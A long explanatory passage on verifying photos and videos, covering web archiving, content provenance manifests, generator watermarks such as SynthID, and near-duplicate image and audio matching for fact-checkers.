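The publishers say they are blocking the Internet Archive because of AI. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a Times spokesperson objecting that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies "unfettered access" to the paper's journalism without permission. Many of these publishers are suing AI companies or trying to sell them licences, and a free copy elsewhere weakens their position.

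The Archive says it is "collateral damage" in someone else's fight. Graham argued against the blocking in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The Archive points out that it limits bulk downloading and monitors for scrapers, and that no publisher has shown that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a scraper that copied articles from the Archive would leave traces in the Archive's logs, not the newspaper's. Publishers would have little evidence even if it were happening. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, called the blocking both terrible and "rational" in a comment that Nieman Lab reprinted. That seems about right. AI can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Fines Schlumberger, the Times was already blocking one of the Archive's crawlers in 2021,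 a year before ChatGPT came out.

The position has not improved much since May. The blocking extends beyond the United States, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. On 25 November 2026 Fines Schlumberger still put the figure at more than 340 American sites and still reported no proof of scraping, so the May count appears to be the latest. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe an "already-measurable" fall in the openness of online information, which they attribute to both publishers' defences and AI companies' behaviour.

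Newspapers' own archives can replace only part of what the Wayback Machine does for verification. They can supply the photo if the newspaper still exists and responds to requests. They are weaker evidence of what the newspaper published on a given day, because the newspaper controls them. They are also incomplete. Graham says a senior researcher at the Times thanked him for the Wayback Machine because it has material the paper can't find in its own archives. Losing the Wayback Machine's copies will probably matter most for local events, where one small outlet may have taken the only pictures. Checkers who find such pages can save them while they are still online.

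### Risks to people who film and people who are filmed

The details that help verify a recording, such as its exact location, the time of filming and an account name, can also lead the police or a militia to the person who made it. In some places, somebody could be killed if these details leaked from the archive. Courts still want this information. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* describes an International Criminal Court protocol for digital evidence that requires the chain of custody and the identity of the source.

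An archive can reduce this risk by sealing the full file, with its metadata, and publishing a copy with the metadata removed and faces blurred. The two files will have different hashes, so the archive should log both, along with the edits made to produce the public copy. A journalist then has to trust the archive that the copy came from the sealed file, unless a court or another trusted party can inspect that file.

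People in the footage usually have even less say than the person filming. They may be victims, prisoners or passers-by, and the archive may keep the footage for decades. OHCHR tells investigators to decide whether they need material before saving it, partly to protect privacy, and to write down in advance who may see each kind of material and when to delete it. Deciding first conflicts with the advice to save material before it disappears, since some evidence will be lost while investigators judge its relevance. But saving everything would mean keeping a lot of private material for no purpose. OHCHR accepts that investigators may collect too much early on, and asks them to record why each item might matter.

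Archives' access rules vary with the danger to people. The Ukrainian Archive, another Mnemonic project, shares its material selectively with bodies that may build legal cases, according to *Mnemonic*, a page by the Alfred Landecker Foundation, a funder. The Wayback Machine is open to everyone, and people who want an archived page removed have to ask. Restricting access protects people but makes an archive less useful for everyday fact-checking, because checkers on deadline can't search a restricted collection. A reasonable compromise would be to let checkers submit a suspect clip and have the archive's staff report whether they hold a match.

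Staff who watch the footage need protection too. Mnemonic's staff turn the sound off when they don't need it and concentrate on harmless details such as street signs, according to Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power*. OHCHR recommends working in pairs, avoiding late nights and warning colleagues before sending them anything graphic.

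## Signed provenance, watermarks and generators' own records

An archive's hashes and timestamps help only if somebody saved the recording before the dispute. A camera or generator can also add evidence of origin when it creates a file, either as signed data attached to the file or as a hidden mark in the picture or sound. The company that runs a generator can keep a searchable record of its output. For a wholly generated file, such a mark or record is often the only trusted reference a checker can use.

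### What a signed manifest contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that Microsoft co-founded and OpenAI later joined. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, defines the manifest, a signed record of where a file came from and how people changed it. The public name for a manifest is a Content Credential. Some cameras support the standard.

1. The camera writes down facts about the picture, such as the time, the camera model and the fact that a sensor captured it. C2PA calls these assertions.
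2. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the picture data. As imgkey's *C2PA manifest structure* explains, this hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because otherwise adding the manifest would change the hash. C2PA calls this a hard binding, since changing a single bit of the picture breaks it.
3. The camera hashes the assertions too, lists all the hashes in a "claim", and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies the signer.
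4. A picture editor at a newspaper crops the photo and lightens the sky. On export, the editing software writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits, and keeps the camera's manifest as history.
5. A reader's software checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, that the signature is valid, and that the hash of the reader's copy matches the one in the newest manifest.

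If every check passes, the reader has exactly the file that the newspaper signed and the list of edits, but not the uncropped photo. The manifest can include a thumbnail of that photo, which might be enough to show that the crop removed a rescue boat. A serious check still requires asking the newspaper for the camera file.

A file's signed history can have gaps. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends adding a manifest only at significant events, such as creation or export, because each manifest needs a signature and a long chain is harder to validate. C2PA (2025) also acknowledges that someone may change a file without updating its provenance data. A later signer can then add a new credential, and the reader has to rely on that signer. That is reasonable when the signer is a known news agency, but a dishonest signer can attach false claims to an old file in the same way.

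Young and colleagues trust signatures made in a company's data centre far more than those made on a device, because the owner of an ordinary PC can tamper with the signing program. Phones are easier to secure, since Android and iOS can report whether anyone has modified the software. The newest version of the standard distinguishes high-security from low-security signers, but platforms have not yet agreed how to show that difference to the public.

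### Recovering a manifest that someone has removed

Manifests are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as things that can remove or break them. C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online database and link the picture to it with a "soft binding". This can be an ID number hidden in the picture as a watermark, or a fingerprint (here a perceptual hash) that software recomputes from the copy being checked.

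Suppose the flood photo reappears without its manifest. The software reads the hidden number, fetches the stored manifest and recomputes the hash. If a website removed the manifest without changing the picture data, the hashes match and the reader has the same evidence as when the manifest was attached. If the website also recompressed the picture, the hashes don't match, but a person can still compare the picture with the stored thumbnail.

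For a file found on social media, recovery will therefore probably give the checker only a lead to the original. They still have to compare the two files themselves.

### SynthID and other generator watermarks

A generator can also use a watermark just to show that its software made or altered a file. The best-known example is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. Its encoder changes the pixels, or the frequencies in a soundtrack, in ways people can't perceive, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. The mark survives a screenshot much better than a manifest does but carries less information. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a positive SynthID result may include neither the model nor the time of generation.

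*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts the figure at over 180 billion by October. That month Google opened a public website for checking files, which it announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026).

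Google's detection website looks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple support is coming, and that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. This is too strong, since real photographs edited with AI also get the mark. For video and sound, the website flags the marked segments, which helps locate a synthetic insert in a genuine clip.

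Google's researchers tested a variant of the image watermark that Google offers to partners. Under the worst of the distortions they tried, the detector caught 99.72% of marked images with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method caught 83.37%. This is the developer's own test, and the results may not apply to the public website. Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If 800,000 of those files had no mark, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 800 were wrongly flagged each day.

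### An outside test of OpenAI's watermark

OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that its images carried the SynthID watermark. Ali (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute, tested this independently in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Ali collected images that people had posted on X between 21 and 28 April and attributed to GPT-Image-2, an image generator that OpenAI released on 21 April. Ali ran 200 of them through OpenAI's checker, along with 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The checker found the watermark in 36 of the images from X and in none of the photographs.

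The overall detection rate was 18%, but it was 65% (36 of 55) for images posted from 25 April on. The 145 images posted earlier account for most of the 164 misses. None of them had the watermark, evidently because OpenAI had not yet switched it on.

The other 19 are harder to explain. Some people may have posted pictures they had made days earlier, but then the share with the mark should have risen over time. It was 72% on 25 April and 65% on 27 April. OpenAI may have been adding the mark for some users or products before others, or heavy editing may have damaged it. Some of the pictures may not have come from GPT-Image-2, since Ali relied on the posters' claims that they had. The daily samples, of 31 images at most, are too small to show which of these explanations are right.

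There were no false alarms among the 200 genuine photographs, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.83% at 95% confidence. All of the photographs were at least twelve years old, so the test doesn't cover recent phone pictures that people have retouched with AI.

Ali also ran four ordinary detectors on the same files, and SynthID caught no fakes that all four had missed. It was more useful as confirmation when Ali required two signals to agree before calling an image fake. Adding SynthID to the four detectors then raised the number of fakes caught from 178 to 183, while the number of genuine photographs wrongly flagged stayed at four.

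### Records that the generator's owner keeps

OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) and again in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that it had internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy". That phrase does not specify how often the search misses a cropped or re-edited clip, or returns a false match.

Suppose a video shows an explosion at a port and nobody can find an original. If a company that runs a video generator finds the same clip among its outputs, generated two hours before the first post, the video is a fake. If the company kept the clip itself, a checker could compare the two versions and see that someone had added a news channel's logo afterwards.

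Storage limits how much a company can keep. A 256-bit fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so fingerprints for 100 billion images would need about 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. But someone reviewing a possible match needs a picture, and adding a 20-kilobyte thumbnail for each image would bring the total to about 2,000 terabytes. Young and colleagues also warn that a company may be unable to move its old records to a better fingerprinting method, presumably because it would need the files again to recompute the fingerprints.

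Access is a larger problem for fact-checkers, because OpenAI described the Sora search tools as internal. OpenAI also withdrew the Sora product on 26 April 2026, and a company has less reason to maintain an index for a product it no longer sells, even though Sora clips will keep circulating for years. Regulators could reasonably require a company to preserve its records after a product closes and to answer queries from courts and accredited checkers.

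### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Manifests, watermarks and fingerprints fail in different ways, so Young and colleagues worked out what happens when a company uses all three and links them to a shared store of manifests. They listed 60 possible combinations of check results and found that 20 give high confidence. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* treats this as a discouraging result.

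That reading is misleading. The 60 are combinations of results from one system, and nobody weighted them by how often they occur. The full list breaks down like this:

| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file | 4 | High |
| A watermark or fingerprint gives only a weaker link | 28 | Low or lowest |
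| No usable link | 12 | None |

Once the attached manifest passes its check, the other two results don't matter, so those 16 rows describe one situation. The number 20 is therefore a poor guide to how many real files a checker could authenticate. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no usable link until C2PA is more common. The list also has a puzzling rating for files where a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest and the hash matches. It rates this only a possible match, although a matching hash should be equally strong evidence however the software found the manifest.

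"High confidence" here means the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed. The analysis also assumes that generation and signing happened in a secure data centre, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary camera.

Young and colleagues advise companies to show the public only high-confidence results, and to clearly distinguish any weaker ones they do show. They would give forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. They also want extra safeguards before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public, because an attacker who can query it without limit may learn how the watermark works.

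Google and OpenAI have gone further than this advice by letting anyone check for a watermark alone, although Google bans bulk checking by software and OpenAI limits the number of requests. This seems defensible, because a checker who wants to know whether Google's software touched a picture doesn't need proof that the copy is exact. But users may wrongly conclude from a detected watermark that the event shown never happened.

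### Making genuine media look synthetic, and the reverse

Young and colleagues call deliberate misuse of these signals a reversal attack. In one version, someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph. The editing tool accurately records that AI was involved, but a website shortens this to the misleading label "AI-generated", and people dismiss the photograph as fake.

In the opposite version, someone gives a synthetic picture credentials that identify it as a camera photo. Validation software will accept them if the signer is still on the trusted list, so the defence depends on how quickly someone reports a stolen certificate and the list's owner removes it. A simpler trick is to change the date in unsigned metadata to make old footage look new or recent footage look old.

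Better displays would stop much of the first attack. Young and colleagues recommend showing which region of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the earlier version. A reader who sees that AI changed only a patch of sky can ignore the edit. The reader is again comparing the picture with a reference, this time supplied by the manifest, and this works only when the platform passes those details on.

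### Cameras and platforms

Camera makers have started to sign photographs. Young and colleagues list models from Nikon, Leica and Canon, and Google's Pixel 10 phone. Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel* describes Google extending signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. These are only a few models, and most people who film an emergency will have some other phone.

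Platforms are probably the weaker link. All of Ali's C2PA checks came back negative, because X strips the metadata from uploads. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted one AI image with valid credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the person posting chose to add it, which someone trying to deceive won't do. A test with one image isn't enough to establish how each platform treats files in general. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since announced plans to support Content Credentials.

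Some videos may also never have been marked. OpenAI said that every Sora video carried C2PA data, and The Verge reported this as fact. A user who examined downloaded Sora 2 videos disputed it in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*. Even if the data is present, viewers would hardly ever see it, as The Verge pointed out.

### Rules in the EU and California

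The European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI output since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported. The mark must be machine-readable. People who use a generator to make a deepfake must also disclose it, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Generators that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published a code of practice in June to help companies comply, and Google announced in July that it was signing it (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026).

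California's rules also began on 2 August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), they cover generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and run a free public detection tool. From January 2027, a bill that the California Legislature passed will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Makers of cameras and phones will have to offer provenance data on devices produced from 2028.

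The platform rule should help checkers most, because it addresses the stripping that leaves so many files without a manifest. Young and colleagues worry that its wording could lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can alter. They also think California's requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is impossible to meet, because skilled attackers can remove even the best current watermarks.

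### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A synthetic file may have no detectable mark for several reasons. The forger may have used an open-source generator that doesn't add one, or a generator from a company outside the scheme. The file may be older than the watermark, like most of the images in Ali's test, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. According to OpenAI's documentation, a "not_detected" result doesn't prove that a person made the file, or even that OpenAI's tools didn't.

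How strongly a missing mark suggests that a picture is real depends on how many deceptive files carry marks, which nobody seems to have measured. If a checker starts with even odds that a picture is synthetic, finding no mark would lower that probability only to 41% if 30% of such fakes had a detectable mark, but to 9% if 90% did. The count of 180 billion marked files doesn't show which percentage is closer to the truth, because someone who wants to deceive can pick a generator that leaves no mark.

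The absence of camera credentials is even weaker evidence that a picture is fake. If 1% of genuine photographs had them and no fakes did, their absence would raise a checker's estimate that a picture is fake from 50% to 50.25%. Young and colleagues fear that people will come to distrust unsigned pictures as signed ones become familiar. This would hurt witnesses to abuses who film with whatever phone they have.

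A checker who gets a negative result should look for a better copy and test again, because sending a picture through a messaging app may remove a mark that the first upload still carries.

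## Matching a file against a large collection

A file with no detectable mark may still have an original in a collection such as a broadcaster's archive or a photo agency's library. Staff can't look through a million pictures, and a cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. Archives and platforms therefore use software that finds near-duplicates, meaning resized, cropped, recompressed or lightly edited copies.

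Most of these systems work in roughly the same order:

1. The software computes a fingerprint of every item in the collection in advance, and of the suspect file when it arrives.
2. It searches an index for the stored fingerprints closest to the suspect's. In a very large collection, the index groups similar fingerprints and searches only the nearest groups, which is much faster but occasionally misses a match.
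3. It keeps a shortlist, perhaps the 50 closest items.
4. It may then compare the suspect file with each item on the shortlist in more detail.
5. It reports a match if the best score passes a threshold, and otherwise reports nothing.

### Perceptual hashes

The simplest fingerprint is a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when the picture still looks similar. A toy version divides a picture into eight squares and measures the brightness of each from 0 to 255. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the median and 0 for the rest.

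| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 90, 60, 210, 170, 80, 50 | 11001100 | 0 |
| Darker, recompressed copy | 172, 149, 63, 28, 181, 137, 52, 21 | 11001100 | 0 |
| Copy with a dark object painted over the first square | 20, 180, 90, 60, 210, 170, 80, 50 | 01101100 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 40, 70, 190, 160, 60, 200, 30, 220 | 00110101 | 6 |

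The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits that differ. Darkening the whole picture lowered the median along with the squares, so the code didn't change. Painting over one square changed two bits, because the median fell below the third square. An archive that accepted distances of up to 2 would find both copies and reject the unrelated picture.

PDQ, a hash from Meta that several companies use to share lists of known images, works on the same principle. It reduces the picture to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values, measures broad patterns of light and dark across the grid, and stores the result as 256 bits. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, so a difference of only 16 bits is good evidence that two pictures share a source.

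A code that records where the light and dark areas of a picture lie will change if those areas move. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured this on 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. The researchers, who work for Original Pictures Technologies, altered 2,000 of the photographs in 35 ways each and searched for the originals. PDQ performed almost perfectly on compressed or resized copies. But it never ranked the original first when they rotated the picture by 15 degrees or cropped it to the middle 70% of each side, which keeps about half the area.

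### Learned descriptors

A learned descriptor is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. Developers train the network on altered versions of many pictures, so that it produces similar numbers for versions of the same picture and different numbers for different pictures. The altered versions include crops and rotations, so the network learns to ignore these changes.

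SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), from Meta, is a widely used example. It represents each picture as 512 numbers, and the similarity score for two pictures is at most 1. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large dataset for training image generators, reports using SSCD to find duplicates that a perceptual hash had missed. Pairs that scored above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while lower-scoring pairs only showed related things. This step removed another 5.22 million images. The 0.75 threshold may be too loose for jobs where a false match matters more, since wrongly deleting a few pictures from a training set does little harm.

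DINOv2, another network, was trained for general image recognition instead of copy detection. The table compares it with SSCD and PDQ on the product photographs. The third column counts an original as found only if it ranked first and passed a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10 million pairs of unrelated pictures.

| Method | Original ranked first | Original ranked first and past the threshold | Ranked first after a crop to 70% of each side | Storage per picture |
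|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% | 0% | 32 bytes |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 87.7% | 61.2% | 91% | 1,536 bytes |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% | 98% | 2,048 bytes |

Storage is manageable even for the longer descriptors, since a billion from SSCD take up about 2 terabytes. Licensing can be a bigger obstacle, because the owners of SSCD's training data released it only for non-commercial research.

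All of these methods do badly on screenshots. When Kazempourradi and colleagues pasted pictures into a screenshot template, PDQ never found the original, and the best of the 21 methods they tested found it 18% of the time. A single fingerprint describes the whole screen, including buttons and comments, so the picture has little influence on it. A checker can avoid much of this problem by cropping the screenshot down to the picture by hand before searching.

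### False matches at scale

Suppose a collection holds a billion pictures and the software wrongly matches one in every billion pairs of unrelated pictures. Each search compares the suspect file with every stored picture, so it produces one false match on average. If the error rate is one in a trillion, a thousand searches produce one false match on average.

The rate of one in 10 million in the table above would therefore be far too high for a collection of that size. It gives about one false match per hundred searches among 98,985 pictures, but a hundred false matches per search among a billion. Kazempourradi and colleagues could not measure rates below one in 100 million, because their test set had only about 2.7 billion unrelated pairs. At that stricter rate, SSCD's recall fell from 71.2% to 69.7% and DINOv2's from 61.2% to 57.1%. Recall may fall further at one in a trillion, but the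 test set is too small to measure by how much.

Most pictures that people upload to a platform aren't copies of anything in its database, so even a low false match rate can produce more false matches than correct ones. Suppose a platform checks a million uploads, of which 1,000 have an original in the collection. If the software finds 700 of those and wrongly matches 1% of the other uploads, it also reports 9,990 false matches. If a stricter threshold lowers the correct matches to 600 but cuts the false match rate to 0.01%, the platform gets about 100 false matches, and 86% of its reports are right. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) concludes from experience at Facebook that a platform working at this scale can act only on high-confidence matches and has to accept missing many copies.

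A fact-checker with one suspect file can look at ten candidate matches in a minute and discard the wrong ones, so she should want a far looser threshold than a platform that acts automatically. An archive that serves both probably needs two thresholds.

Even a strict threshold won't separate pictures that are nearly identical. Amazon sellers put the same artwork on cases for many phone models, and the researchers had removed most of these near-copies from their test. When they restored the near-copies and counted them as false matches, the threshold had to be so strict that no method found more than 24% of the originals. News archives have the same problem when a photographer takes twenty frames of a handshake in two seconds. An archive can solve this by grouping such frames under one entry, so that a match with any of them leads to the whole set.

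### The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge

Facebook's researchers and two universities organised a public contest to show that copy detection was not the solved problem it was reputed to be. They collected a million reference images and tens of thousands of altered images, only one in five of which had its original in the reference collection. Software made about 60% of the alterations and human editors made the rest. The contest also included deepfakes on a small scale, because some of the pictures showed paid actors and the organisers ran a face-swapping program on about half of those before altering them further.

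The main score was micro-average precision, which is higher when a system ranks correct matches above incorrect ones in a single list covering all searches. For example, suppose there are four true matches, and a system's list, from most to least confident, reads right, right, wrong, right. The share of correct entries down to each right answer is 100%, 100% and 75%, and the missed match counts as zero, so the average is 69%. A system that ranks well within each search can still score badly if its confidence scores are not comparable across pictures.

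*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which about 200 participants tried to match altered pictures to their originals. The hardest alterations were severe crops and pasting the picture onto an unrelated one. The strongest system still found the original about half the time when only 6% to 12% of its area remained. False matches often showed the same object or face from a slightly different angle. Every leading entry did worse on faces than on other pictures, which is a problem for anyone tracing a deepfake.

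Contestants could either store one short descriptor per image or compare pairs of images by any method. Pairwise comparison scored up to 20 points higher, but the winning pairwise entry used 33 neural networks and needed about 900 gigabytes to store its data on the million reference images, while the short descriptors needed about one gigabyte. At the same rate, a billion images would need about 900 terabytes for the pairwise entry and one terabyte for the descriptors.

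In *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a network to track which pixels of an altered picture came from which part of the original. It scored 88.7% on the contest's data when comparing pairs and 72.6% with a single descriptor per image. The pairwise version found 83.9% of the originals with the threshold set so that 90% of its reported matches were correct.

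The 90% precision depends on the contest's mixture, in which one search in five has a match. For every 1,000 searches with an original and 4,000 without, the system would report 839 correct matches and about 93 false ones. If all 93 came from the searches without an original, 2.3% of those searches would return a false match. On a platform where one upload in a thousand has a match, the same settings would then produce about 28 false matches for each correct one.

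The contest also favors systems trained on its own data. In micro-average precision, SSCD scored 76% and DINOv2 70% on the product photographs, but 80% and 44% on a sample of the contest's pictures, partly because SSCD was trained with the same kinds of alteration. An archive should test methods on its own material before choosing one.

### Checking the shortlist with local features

Pairwise comparison often relies on local features, small details such as the corner of a window that software can still recognise after someone resizes or rotates the picture. The software pairs up similar details in the two pictures, then counts how many pairs fit the same shift, rotation and change of size. Photographs of two different streets may share a few similar corners, but those corners will rarely line up in this way.

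When Kazempourradi and colleagues required at least 12 agreeing pairs, false matches fell from 180 to 104 in 26,820 searches that had no original, and DINOv2's recall dropped by less than a point, to 60.4%. They had expected this check to remove the false matches that a descriptor lets through, but many of the remaining errors were near-copies such as the phone cases, which line up as well as true copies do. They found no setting that raised recall without also allowing more false matches.

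This seems to contradict the contest, where detailed comparison helped a lot. The most likely explanation is that the collections differed, because the contest's organisers had removed the most obvious near-copies from theirs beforehand. The contest's winners also used trained networks to compare regions of the pictures, which is a more powerful check than counting matching corners.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tried a much looser threshold on the descriptor, with the same 12-pair check. The software found 79.3% of the originals, but it also returned a wrong picture in 16.4% of the searches that had no original. That error rate makes the setting useless for a platform, but a fact-checker who looks at every result would gladly accept it. Searching a billion pictures would produce many more wrong suggestions, so the setting works best for a collection of modest size, such as one newspaper's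 archive.

### Edits that change the content

Most of the alterations in the 2021 contest leave the scene as it was. A forger usually wants to change the scene, so Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LookupForensics*, built a dataset of such forgeries. It has 40,000 genuine images, 40,000 forged versions of them and a reference collection of 800,000. The forgeries come in four equal groups:

- copying an object to another place in the same picture
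- pasting in an object from a different picture
- removing an object
- replacing the colours

The researchers ran two basic methods on both datasets. GIST, an older method, summarises the layout of a picture without training, and MultiGrain uses a neural network. Both had lower micro-average precision on the forgeries than on the contest's data, at 47.8% against 59.8% for GIST and 70.2% against 82.0% for MultiGrain.

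The forgeries may well be harder, but these numbers are weak evidence of that. Douze and colleagues had adjusted the contest's alterations until basic methods scored between 10% and 40%, so scores of 60% and 82% suggest that Cui and colleagues tested on an easier version of the contest. At least one of the published figures for GIST must also be wrong, because it cannot rank the contest's originals first 68% of the time but in the top ten only 64% of the time.

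On the new dataset, MultiGrain ranked the right original first for 79.5% of pictures with an object copied inside them, but its micro-average precision was only 25.6%. At a threshold strict enough for 90% of its reported matches to be correct, it found fewer than 1% of the originals. It gave the right originals scores no better than those of many wrong matches for other pictures.

Kazempourradi and colleagues saw the same pattern with newer methods on 6,000 edited product photographs. SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of them. But the original passed the threshold only 33% of the time when the edit covered a quarter of the picture, compared with 99% when it covered 1%. So an archive that searches on behalf of fact-checkers should show them the few closest pictures even when none passes the threshold, because otherwise it will hide the originals of the most heavily altered copies.

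A picture with a pasted object has two originals, one for the background and one for the object. Cui and colleagues' software therefore guesses whether and where a picture was edited, cuts out the suspicious part and searches for it separately. This raised MultiGrain's score from 70.2% to 82.5%. But the software searches only if its blind detector classifies the picture as forged, so it never searches for the originals of a forgery that fools the detector. That order makes little sense for verification, where convincing forgeries matter most. The detector had also trained on the same four types of forgery and would probably miss others.

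### Video and sound

Video matching mostly applies picture matching to individual frames. Meta's vPDQ computes a PDQ code for a frame at regular intervals, and the score is the share of the suspect clip's frames that have a close match in the stored video. Other systems average the descriptors of all the frames into a single descriptor.

Sound matching depends on timing. A program such as audfprint picks out the loudest peaks in the sound at each moment and turns pairs of peaks into codes. Suppose a suspect clip has codes at 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 seconds, and an archived speech has the same codes at 313.0, 314.5 and 316.0 seconds. Each code occurs 312 seconds later in the speech than in the clip, whereas the time differences between chance matches would vary. The program can therefore report that the clip begins 312 seconds into the speech.

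This saves a checker from watching a two-hour recording to find one sentence. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, another program of this type, Chromaprint, found the source of every ten-second excerpt of speech or music. It also located short excerpts and simulated re-recordings to within half a second in 98.9% of cases. Nearly all the sound fingerprints failed when the pitch or speed had been changed, which people often do to clips they upload.

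Because a video's pictures and sound can come from different sources, the checker should search for each separately. If somebody has put a genuine speech over unrelated footage, the sound will lead to the speech and the frames to the source of the footage.

There is less evidence on video than on pictures. The test collection had only 443 clips, each five seconds long and many from the same few films. Averaged SSCD descriptors ranked the right clip first 95.8% of the time but passed the threshold only 54.3% of the time, because clips from one film resembled each other. Footage of a minister who speaks at the same podium every week would probably cause the same problem. Nearly all the methods also failed when somebody had shrunk the video into a corner of another one, as people do in reaction videos.

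### Searching encrypted fingerprints

A company that runs an image generator could let outsiders search fingerprints of every image the generator has produced, but the fingerprints may reveal private information. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program that turned stored descriptors back into small, blurry pictures in which the type of object was recognisable. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, worry that a leaked fingerprint could reveal part of a user's prompt.

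Nobody can read the proposed registry, not even the company that fills it. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

1. The company computes a 96-bit perceptual hash of each image it generates, using a network called DinoHash. It encrypts the hash with a key that several organisations hold jointly, signs it and stores it.
2. A person with a suspect image computes its hash and encrypts it in the same way.
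3. The server counts how many bits differ between the encrypted query and each stored hash, and checks whether the number is below a threshold, such as 8.
4. The server combines all the results into one encrypted yes or no, and the organisations decrypt that answer together.

The main obstacle is speed. One comparison took 0.137 seconds on a server with 56 processors, so a search of 1,000 entries took over two minutes. At that rate, one server would need more than four years to search a billion entries, and answering within ten seconds would require nearly 14 million servers. Singhi and colleagues acknowledge that the design may be impractical at large scale, and suggest a faster scheme that relies on several organisations not colluding.

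Singhi and colleagues' estimate of false matches also looks optimistic, because it treats the 96 bits as independent coin tosses. If they were, two unrelated hashes would differ in 8 bits or fewer only about twice in 10^18 comparisons. But real pictures have a lot in common, so their hashes do too. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a DinoHash model and set its threshold using real unrelated pictures, it found only 23.7% of altered copies at a false match rate of one in 10 million, compared with 49.5% for PDQ. They tested product photographs, many on plain white backgrounds, so DinoHash may do better on the AI images that Singhi and colleagues had in mind.

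If the registry has no match, the system falls back on a classifier that judges from the image alone. The best version averaged 78.0% accuracy over four commercial generators, on test sets that were half real and half synthetic. It got 98.0% on images from DALL-E 3 but only 58.4% on those from DALL-E 2, and all four generators date from 2023 or earlier. A registry match is much stronger evidence than the classifier's result, so the user needs to know which of the two produced the answer. Even a match doesn't give a fact-checker a copy of the registered image to show readers. Singhi and colleagues mention that companies could store encrypted copies of the images and decrypt them under agreed conditions, which would solve this.

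A company can combine fingerprints with a hidden watermark. When Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked their product photographs, the watermark survived in 62% of the altered copies, and DINOv2 matched 61%. At least one of the two worked for 69%. The company should compute the fingerprints after adding the watermark, because for one standard perceptual hash, the ISCC Image-Code, the watermark alone stopped 62% of pictures from matching their unmarked versions.

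### Matching in daily use

Platforms have used this technology for years. Many companies use PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image fingerprint, to recognise known images of child abuse. Facebook has used copy detection to remove copies of the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, and to find new copies of pictures that fact-checkers have already investigated so that they don't have to check the same picture twice.

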